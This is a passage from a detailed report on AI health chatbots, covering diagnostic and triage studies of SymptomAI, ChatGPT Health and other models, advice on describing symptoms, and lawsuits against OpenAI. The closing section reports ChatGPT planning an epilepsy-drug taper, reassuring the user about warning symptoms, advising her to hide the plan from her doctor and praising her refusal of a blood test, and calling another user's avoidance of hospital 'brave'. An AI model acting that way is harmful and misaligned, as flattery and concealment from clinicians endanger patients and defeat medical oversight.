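In the base style, the user decided how much to say. In the other four styles, the chatbot led the interview and asked at most two questions at a time.

To judge the chatbot's answers, the researchers asked participants to report, either straight after the chat or two weeks later, any diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, and 1,228 did so. Three family doctors examined 517 of these cases. For each case, two of the doctors read the conversation with the chatbot's suggestions blacked out, and each wrote a list of five possible diagnoses. The third compared their lists with the chatbot's without knowing which was which.

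All four interviewing styles beat the base style. The two styles based on doctors' standard questions included the right diagnosis in their first five suggestions in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two dynamic styles, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average advantage of 27.57% over the base style but don't make clear whether this is a relative gain or percentage points. The base style's accuracy would be roughly 59% if the gain is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. Either gain is large for a change only to the instructions.

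The extra questions may not explain all of the difference in scores. The interviewing styles also required the model to finish with five possible diagnoses, while base conversations didn't always end with a list. The base style may therefore have scored lower partly because of the form of its answers.

Two of the published conversations show how much the outcome also depends on the user. In one, a person typed only "Fatigue". The chatbot asked how long it had lasted, how severe it was and what other symptoms there were, and the person answered "Headache". After more questions, the person said the fatigue had lasted about a year. The chatbot then listed many general causes and gave tips on sleep and exercise. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, but the clinician who reviewed the chat thought it contained too little information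 to support that diagnosis.

In the other case, the person's first message described an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain, bloating and cloudy urine. The chatbot asked when the symptoms had started, how bad the pain was, what helped, and whether the person had a fever. It ranked a urinary tract infection first, which matched the reported diagnosis, and advised seeing a doctor soon. This case was easier than the first, and its opening message was much better.

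### The comparison with clinicians

The doctor who judged the three lists ranked SymptomAI's best in more than half of the 517 cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Its list was also more likely than a clinician's to contain the reported diagnosis. SymptomAI and the clinicians did about equally well when the clinicians felt confident, but SymptomAI did better when they didn't.

This shows that the model is good at producing a list of possible diagnoses from a transcript, which is only part of what a doctor does. The clinicians could not ask their own questions, examine anyone, open a medical record or look anything up. Breda and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who ran the interview might have gathered different information. They argue that the effect is probably subtle, because SymptomAI also did better than the clinicians on conversations that the clinicians rated as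 complete. That responds fairly well to the concern about missing questions, but it does not address the lack of examinations and records.

A longer list also hides how often the first answer is wrong. Across the 1,228 people with a reported diagnosis, the right condition was in the top five in 72.6% of cases but in first place in only 43.2%. An LLM scored this larger group, and when it disagreed with the doctors, it was usually more lenient. Accuracy reached 89.6% for mental health conditions but only about 60% for digestive problems and for the group that includes diabetes, thyroid and kidney disease. Many illnesses in that group need a blood test to confirm.

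The study has other limits:

- The "right" diagnosis was whatever the participant reported, and some people may have misremembered or misunderstood it. Their providers may also have been mistaken.
- Fewer than one in ten of those who finished a conversation reported a usable diagnosis. People who recovered without seeing anyone are missing.
- The team left out conversations that were too thin to assess, which probably raised the accuracy.
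- Some participants already had a diagnosis when they started the chat, and may have known which symptoms to mention.
- About two-thirds of the participants were women, and all of them used Fitbit.
- Google employees designed the study, ran it and wrote it up.

To check whether SymptomAI's results held beyond Fitbit users, the researchers separately surveyed 1,509 people from a general American panel. The model's top-five accuracy was 77.7%, which suggests that it can diagnose a wider population. But the survey didn't test how well it interviews people, because respondents answered a questionnaire that the researchers later rearranged to look like a chat.

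### Why the two studies seem to disagree

SymptomAI's 72.6% and the Oxford trial's 34.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that chatbots have become twice as good. Bean and colleagues scored what the person wrote down at the end, whereas the Google team scored the model's own list of five and didn't ask the Fitbit users which condition they now thought they had.

The Oxford figure closest to SymptomAI's is the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and that was 66% to 73%. The match with 72.6% is partly a coincidence. SymptomAI had five guesses and had to hit one particular diagnosis, while the Oxford chatbots usually made two or three suggestions and could match anything on the doctors' combined list. But the similarity does mean that the two studies contradict each other much less than their headlines suggest.

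Breda and colleagues attribute the poor Oxford result largely to people giving incomplete or inaccurate information. The Oxford numbers only partly support this. The model named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than alone, and better questions could help to reduce that loss. People in turn named a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the chatbot had mentioned one. A better interview might help there too, if it leads to a clearer answer, but SymptomAI did not test this.

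Asking questions doesn't always help, either. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which researchers gave LLMs incomplete cases and let them request more information. Simply telling the models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. But those models were older, and SymptomAI's instructions were much more detailed, with a list of topics in two of the styles and a limit on questions per message.

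### Newer models and more knowledgeable users

Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. When the Google team gave the saved SymptomAI conversations to later versions of Gemini, the lists of diagnoses improved only slightly. This test did not measure whether the later versions would have asked better questions. Current chatbots probably interview people better than GPT-4o did in 2024, but no published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with the models people use at the end of 2026.

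In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers responds to the complaint about old models by saying that studies of newer ones point to the same problems. However, those studies looked at triage, and advising people where to seek care is a different task from naming a condition.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a trial larger than Oxford's, in which 6,360 people used either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine. Each person read one of 48 vignettes, guessed what was wrong without help, and then answered again after using the tool. Comparing the two answers can show whether the chatbot changed someone's mind for better or worse, which the Oxford trial could not show. The registry lists the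 study as completed, but the entry contains no results.

People with medical training seem to get much more out of an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got it right and none of the others did. Students around their fourth year know which findings matter and can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one. The Oxford participants mostly lacked both skills, and a patient at home can only partly make up for lacking them.

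### What a good symptom description contains

A patient can supply the facts that SymptomAI's questions were meant to draw out, without waiting for the chatbot to ask. Anyone with a sudden severe headache, chest pain, trouble breathing or weakness on one side should call for help before typing anything. For less urgent problems, a useful description covers:

- what the symptom is and exactly where it is
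- when it began, and whether it came on suddenly or gradually
- how bad it is, and for pain, what it feels like (sharp, dull, burning, cramping)
- whether it is constant or comes and goes, and how long each episode lasts
- what makes it better or worse, including food, movement, position and medicines
- other symptoms that came with it, and important ones that are absent, such as fever
- age, sex, any chance of pregnancy, existing conditions and current medicines
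- possible causes, such as recent travel, an injury, a new activity or contact with someone ill
- how it affects sleep, work and normal activities

Compare "I keep getting bad stomach pain, what is it?" with a fuller version:

> I'm a 44-year-old woman. Since Tuesday I've had three attacks of pain under my right ribs. Each began about an hour after dinner and lasted two to three hours. The pain is steady, about 7 out of 10, and spreads to my right shoulder blade. I felt sick but didn't vomit. I have no fever and my skin and eyes aren't yellow. Antacids didn't help. I take no medicines and can't be pregnant.

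The short message could describe dozens of conditions. The longer one points towards gallstones, and the details about fever and yellow skin help show how urgent the problem is.

It is better to leave out a theory at first, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and a question like "Could this be stress?" invites an answer about stress. As with a test result, the user can have the chatbot ask its own questions first, preferably one or two at a time. Each question is worth answering, even when the answer is no, because the absence of a symptom can rule out a condition.

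When the chatbot suggests possible conditions, the user can ask which facts support each one, which count against it, and which condition would be the most dangerous to miss. Neither study tested this advice, but it addresses the step where the Oxford participants lost the most. Writing down the whole list, with the reasons, also gives a doctor more information than naming only the condition the user thought most likely.

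## Deciding whether to seek care, and how soon

A person with a new symptom can often manage without knowing its cause, but still has to choose between waiting at home, booking an appointment and going to hospital. Under-triage, or treating a problem as less urgent than it is, can delay lifesaving treatment, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money, though it also adds to crowding in emergency departments. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between these errors, so a useful test has to report each one separately.

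An early study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, compared four tools with emergency physicians on the cases of 37 real patients. The advice was unsafe in 41% of cases for GPT-3.5, 22% for GPT-4, and, among conventional symptom checkers, 19% for WebMD and 14% for Ada. The sample was small, so GPT-4's 22% represents only eight patients. Much larger tests followed in 2026, and the best known examined ChatGPT Health.

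### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it in January. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. Three doctors used published guidelines to assign each vignette to one of four levels:

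- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: have a doctor's appointment in the next few weeks
- C: be seen by a doctor in 24 to 48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

Half the vignettes had a single right level. For the other half, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers then varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether someone else remarked on how serious the problem was, and whether there was an obstacle such as poor insurance or no transport. This gave 16 variations of each vignette and 960 responses in total, each from a new conversation. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

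These are the results for the vignettes with a single right level:

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. Its errors in the home-care cases were fairly mild, since it mostly advised patients to book an appointment and never sent them to an emergency department. The table shows that about one in five of the patients who could have waited a day or two were told to go to the emergency department now, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that no patient without an emergency was sent there.

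ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the home-care cases when it had only symptoms, but 34.4% when it also had normal findings. For a patient with a sore throat and a slight fever, it always advised staying at home when given a negative strep test, but without the test it usually advised seeing a doctor within two days. Most people at home have no test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

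### The emergencies it missed

The 51.6% figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all from just four vignettes. The vignettes described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin), each with and without test results.

Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one version, the blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean the person is tiring and no longer breathing well enough. ChatGPT Health described this as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

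The other five misses all came from the version of the ketoacidosis case with blood tests, according to the supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times. With the blood tests, it sometimes called the condition early or mild and the normal potassium and kidney results reassuring. More data may therefore lead a model to play down an emergency, although the difference the added data made across the two emergencies was small enough to be due to chance.

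Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Senior author Girish Nadkarni told Michigan Public that the tool had trouble with more complicated cases with an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The patient with asthma, for example, was not yet in obvious danger but could soon have been.

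In the peer review file for Ramaswamy's paper, a reviewer pointed out that the chatbot's miss rate is lower if the textbook cases count too. Together, the two sets give 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. The same reviewer objected that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because most of the variations barely changed the answers. Both points are fair. Neither 17% nor 51.6% estimates the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, since each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

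### Reassurance from other people

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the test was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients. Remarks from other people, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, did have an effect in the borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable. The share of answers that shifted to a different level rose from 3.3% without a remark to 13.3% with one (odds ratio 11.7).

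This finding is weaker than it sounds, because some of the remarks were alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifted answers were still at a level the doctors accepted. In the cases with one right answer, the remarks did not make under-triage more common. But ChatGPT Health already tended to recommend waiting in borderline cases. When the doctors would have accepted either the emergency department or a visit within two days, it recommended the slower option 72.7% of the time.

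### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can display a banner reading "Help is available" with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The team tested it on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 versions. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about a particular method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without blood tests and in none of the 16 to the version with normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the danger.

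The alert banner looks unrelated to the danger a person was in, which is a serious fault in a safety feature. In the study's supplementary tables, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the person had a suicide method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they did not. Nadkarni described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), because they appeared more reliably for people who had not identified a method. Seven scenarios are too few to support that stronger conclusion. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

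The written answer is separate from the banner and was usually better. In the psychiatric cases with a single right level, one of ChatGPT Health's 64 responses recommended care that was too slow.

### Does the format of the test explain the result?

People do not normally ask a chatbot to answer with a single letter. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Sydney, where most of the team works, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

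They began with 17 new scenarios, including an asthma attack that needed emergency care. When GPT-5.2 had to answer by choosing a letter, it picked the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs. Gemini 3 Flash picked it in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When the three models could answer in their own words, each recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

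This seemed to show that ordinary conversation would fix the problem, and an early version of the paper argued that it would. The team then ran a closer replication, testing six models on Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes. They changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both, but kept the medical facts the same.

| Question and answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
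|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answer as a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text did slightly worse than the original prompt across all the vignettes, and it appeared to do much worse in the emergencies. The researchers dropped their general claim about natural conversation.

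They then looked at what the models had written in the emergencies. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models in the test, had also converted each free-text answer into one of the four levels. These two put every emergency answer they marked as too slow at level C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the actual advice was more urgent. For the asthma attack without test results, the models typically told the patient to go to an urgent care clinic or emergency department within hours. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, they advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. Mount Sinai's scale has no level for "today", so this advice fell between C and D.

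Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or report. A single-letter answer cannot express such a plan, and a test with only one message ends before the patient can reply.

### What survives of each side's claim

The Australian results make it hard to defend 51.6% as a general failure rate. The figure comes from two conditions, and much of it depends on how answers are requested and scored. One doctor who checked some of the Australian team's results also disagreed that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department, but three doctors had agreed on the original level after consulting guidelines.

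Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they cannot show that its mistakes came from the format. They note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in their plain versions, which had no remarks or obstacles. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it is, because in the asthma case without test results, the plain version was the only one of 16 in which it chose the emergency department.

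The Australian team's own results also support some of Mount Sinai's concerns. The models under-triaged that asthma case in most runs, whatever the format. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original ketoacidosis prompt without blood tests, it recommended emergency care in all 8 runs that had no remark from another person, but in only 1 of the 8 that included one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 runs. Other people's opinions may therefore affect some models more than Mount Sinai found they affected ChatGPT Health. The Australian paper does not address the crisis banner, so Mount Sinai's finding about it stands.

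OpenAI's objection was similar to the Australian team's. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions and add context. It also said that only a limited number of people had access while it worked on safety, but a wider release began in July.

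The point about conversation is reasonable, but real conversations introduce new errors. A patient may not own a ketone meter, may misread it, or may remember only the reassuring part of a conditional plan. In the Oxford trial, people who talked freely with a chatbot did not choose a better course of action than people who used other sources. OpenAI's defence also depends on the chatbot asking the right questions before it gives advice.

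### How often chatbots ask before they advise

Hua and colleagues designed CARE-Bench, released in August, to measure this. It contains 500 cases built from real medical conversations and questions, most of them revealed in stages. At each stage, the right response is to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Urgent care includes same-day care, so "be seen today" would count as right on CARE-Bench where it did not on the Mount Sinai scale.

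The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages. Given only the patient's words, the models chose the right action 32.7% to 52.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised that range to 46.1% to 63.9%.

The models did worst when the right response was to ask for more information. They asked only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the extra instruction, and usually recommended a non-urgent visit instead. They correctly identified 72.9% of urgent cases without the instruction and 75.8% with it.

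The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for six of them without the extra instruction:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases wrongly called urgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% |

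The models that missed fewer urgent cases generally raised more false alarms. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed the most, so medical training does not guarantee safe triage. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 51 urgent stages, and each one changes a figure by about two percentage points. The team limited the length of the answers, which may have cut off some recommendations. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the answers, though two human reviewers mostly agreed with its classifications.

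### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots leaned strongly towards caution in a test of mental health cases. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 vignettes covering problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. The chatbots had to classify each case as needing routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate help.

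The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. In the missed cases, they often identified that the person was getting much worse, but treated the absence of an obvious sign, such as suicidal intent or violence, as reassuring. The error in Mount Sinai's asthma case was much the same.

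In 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%), the chatbots advised care that was too urgent. They over-triaged 53.8% of routine cases and 80.4% of those that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, since clinicians who rated the same vignettes also disagreed more about the intermediate cases.

The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in mostly the same order but used different cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots detected emergencies just as well. The researchers tested the adjustment on reworded versions of the same cases, so it may not work as well on new ones.

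The 5.5% is probably optimistic for ordinary use. An LLM wrote the messages, which contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write that much or mention everything that matters. Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs two of the authors.

### Newer models and other kinds of tool

Results also vary between products. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the Mount Sinai vignettes to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. According to Weilnhammer and colleagues, it rated 12.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. All of these errors occurred when it was given only symptoms, which is the information most patients have.

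*Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) found most LLMs comparable to physicians on its basic triage cases, though several recommended self-care much too rarely. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o, were already old by then. CARE-Bench included some of the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their developers have since replaced both. No published study appears to have repeated the Mount Sinai test on the version of ChatGPT's health feature released to the public in July. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions.

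Evidence from real patients is even scarcer. Cheng (2026), writing for 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed what people intended to do and what care they actually sought after using a symptom-assessment platform. Users became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of care. Use of care is the outcome that matters most, but the platform was not a general chatbot.

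### The arithmetic of missed cases and false alarms

The earlier eye-screening arithmetic also applies to urgent care. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 20 of them have an emergency. The chatbot tells 90% of those 20 to go to hospital, along with 20% of the other 980.

The chatbot catches 18 emergencies but tells 2 people who need urgent help that they can wait. It also sends 196 people to hospital who do not need to go, so only about 8% of the 214 people it sends have an emergency. Among the 786 people it does not send, the risk of an emergency is about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 50 before anyone asked the chatbot. The advice therefore separates people by risk quite well, despite both kinds of error.

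Suppose the company makes the chatbot more or less cautious without making it any better at telling cases apart. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the figures in the other two rows are also invented.

| Setting | Emergencies sent to hospital | Others sent to hospital | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 70% | 5% | 6 | 49 | 22% |
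| Middle | 90% | 20% | 2 | 196 | 8% |
| More cautious | 95% | 40% | 1 | 392 | 5% |

Moving from the least cautious setting to the middle one catches four more emergencies but adds 147 false alarms, or about 37 for each extra emergency caught. The next step catches only one more and adds another 196 false alarms. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the emergency, what a hospital visit costs the patient, and how full the hospital is. People who have had several false alarms may also start to ignore later warnings.

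A company can reduce both kinds of error only by making the tool better at separating urgent cases from the rest. It can do this by having the LLM ask better questions or follow rules that already work. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a telephone triage system in which an LLM selects one of the guidelines that nurses use and works through its questions. The system was right in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for an unaided LLM. On a subset of 50 cases, LLMs without the guidelines over-triaged up to 50%, while the full system over-triaged at most 2%. A company helped develop the system, which worked from a written intake note rather than a patient's own messages.

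A tool can also defer a decision when its uncertainty is high. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of a written reply. With a permitted error of 5%, a few early answers were enough for the best model to determine whether there was an emergency for about half of users. The rest would need to answer more questions. Bontrup concludes that such models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace the systems that now do this.

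### How to ask a chatbot about urgency

If none of the warning signs below is present, a few habits could help avoid the failures seen in these tests. The habits are inferences from the results, and nobody has tested them as a set.

- Describe how the problem has changed over the past hours, and whether any treatment has worked. "I've used my inhaler four times since this morning and I'm still wheezing" tells the chatbot more than "I'm wheezing".
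- Leave out other people's opinions about how serious it is.
- Have the chatbot ask its questions first, as with any symptom, then ask whether to go now, be seen today or wait, and what would change that advice.
- If the answer depends on a check, do it straight away. Anyone who can't do it should take the more urgent option.

People should never follow advice to wait if they have a strong feeling that something is wrong, and the advice no longer applies once their symptoms get worse. Advice to seek care sooner is often a false alarm, but a person with no warning signs can quickly check it with a nurse line or pharmacist.

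### When to call emergency services without asking a chatbot

Mount Sinai advises people to seek medical care directly for worsening or worrying symptoms, including chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state. The list below adds other widely recognised warning signs. For any of them, call 911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom, 112 in the European Union or the local emergency number elsewhere:

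- chest pain, pressure or tightness that does not go away, or that spreads to the arm, jaw, neck or back
- a face that droops on one side, weakness or numbness in an arm or leg, trouble speaking or sudden loss of vision, even if it passes
- severe difficulty breathing, choking, or blue or grey lips
- an asthma attack that a rescue inhaler does not relieve
- sudden swelling of the lips, tongue or throat, especially with trouble breathing
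- a sudden, extremely severe headache
- fever with a stiff neck, confusion or a rash that does not fade under pressure
- sudden confusion, unusual drowsiness or loss of consciousness
- a first seizure, one that lasts more than five minutes, or several in a row
- heavy bleeding that does not stop, or a serious injury
- in someone with diabetes, high ketones or high blood sugar with vomiting, deep or fast breathing, or drowsiness
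- a suicide attempt, or an immediate danger of one

People with thoughts of suicide who are not in immediate danger can call or text 988 in the United States at any hour, even if a chatbot doesn't give them the number. The list does not cover every emergency. Babies, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems may need urgent care for milder symptoms.

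## Changing treatment or delaying care on a chatbot's advice

The triage tests used invented patients, so they could not show harm to real people. Evidence of that harm comes from a small number of individual cases, most of them lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026. These cases mix three kinds of evidence. Medical findings, such as a blood level or a recorded cause of death, usually come from professionals with no stake in the dispute. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, but lawyers or reporters choose which parts the public sees. The claims in a lawsuit are one side's account, and no court appears to have tested any of those described here.

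### Bowen Wan and her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle. Doctors had diagnosed her with epilepsy when she was 14, and the drug lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 she learned she was losing her job. She feared the drug was affecting her speech and memory, and that this would count against her in interviews.

The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, and Colliander (2026) summarises its findings in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*. In January, ChatGPT drew up schedules to cut her dose from 400 mg a day to nothing within weeks. She soon described confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures. ChatGPT explained these as her brain readjusting, and at one point told her she had no reason at all to worry. In her last message, on 11 February, she asked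 about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that the pain was not dangerous.

She raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, or about six times a day if they all fell within the roughly 25 days it lasted. She had clearly noticed that something might be wrong, but she kept asking ChatGPT, which had given her the plan. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it did not.

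Wan died on 12 February. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), and the lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that it would have been malpractice for him to stop a drug that was clearly helping.

Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. Their lawsuit adds several claims:

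- No doctor had recommended the taper, as KIRO 7's *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports.
- ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.
- It advised her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment in late January. When the doctor there wanted a blood test that would have revealed her drug level, she declined, and ChatGPT praised her for it.
- The taper contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out that this remains untested in court.

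SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine as prescribed, so the recorded cause of death doesn't establish whether stopping the drug contributed. The low drug level and the seizure-like episodes described in her messages make it likely that it did. It is harder to know whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" (Colliander gives the phrase in Swedish). It said the case involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. Wan was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT the day after she died. But the company was still offering it in January 2026, months after making a newer model the default.

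### Why stopping a medicine can be dangerous

Epilepsy drugs make it harder for large groups of nerve cells to fire together in the bursts that cause a seizure. They do not cure epilepsy, so the protection fades as the drug leaves the blood. If the drug level drops quickly, seizures may return more often or more severely than before. They can also progress to status epilepticus, an emergency in which a seizure does not stop by itself or one follows another without recovery in between.

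A slow reduction lowers the risk of this rebound, but the person still ends up without protection from seizures. Doctors therefore usually consider withdrawing treatment only after a patient has gone years without a seizure. Wan was still having several a month, so stopping treatment was the wrong decision however carefully the schedule was calculated.

SUDEP is the sudden death of a person with epilepsy when an examination finds no other cause. It kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, and frequent convulsive seizures are the strongest known risk factor. Many of these deaths happen at night, when nobody is there to help.

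Stopping can also seem to work at first, since side effects may fade within days and the next serious seizure could be weeks away. Someone who restarts lamotrigine after more than a few days off it may need to build up from a low dose again, because returning straight to the full dose raises the risk of a severe skin reaction.

Other common medicines carry risks of their own when people stop them suddenly:

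| Medicine | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Beta blockers, for the heart or blood pressure | Chest pain, a racing heart or a heart attack |
| Steroid tablets taken for weeks or longer | A dangerous drop in blood pressure, because the body has stopped making enough of its own steroid |
| Benzodiazepines, such as Xanax | Severe anxiety, confusion and seizures |
| Clonidine, for blood pressure | A sharp rise in blood pressure |
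| Blood thinners | A clot or a stroke |
| Insulin, in type 1 diabetes | Diabetic ketoacidosis, within a day or two |

A new symptom after a dose change could be withdrawal, the original illness coming back, or something unrelated. A patient might describe all three in the same words, so telling them apart often takes an examination or a blood test. ChatGPT had no results from either when it told Wan that her brain was adjusting.

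### Scott Winters and the pulmonary embolism

Unlike Wan's case, which was about stopping a treatment, Scott Winters's is mainly about not seeking one. Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, nearly died in July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks the arteries of the lungs. He sued OpenAI and Altman on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes many of the chats and several hospital notes, but his lawyers chose all of them.

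Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed him. In 2024 they diagnosed him with bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and a chronic prostate condition. That October he asked ChatGPT about numbness in his thigh, and the reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such reminders became less frequent the longer he used it. By March 2025 ChatGPT's replies included supplement doses for morning, midday and evening.

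In June he began having severe dizzy spells, and one forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him that day and said his condition appeared stable. He then spent most of his time in a recliner. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and that staying reclined was right. Once, when he was lying on the floor and too dizzy to stand, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair. It explained how to shuffle back to the chair but did not tell him to get medical help.

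He told ChatGPT that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and it called his choice "incredibly brave". In the hours before the embolism, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Pain there can come from a clot in the deep veins of the leg or pelvis, where most pulmonary embolisms begin.

On 13 July he became short of breath, with chest pain and palpitations, and called 911. Scans found massive clots in both lungs. His doctors thought that lack of movement had caused the clots, and that smaller ones might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. One doctor wrote that he did not have dysautonomia.

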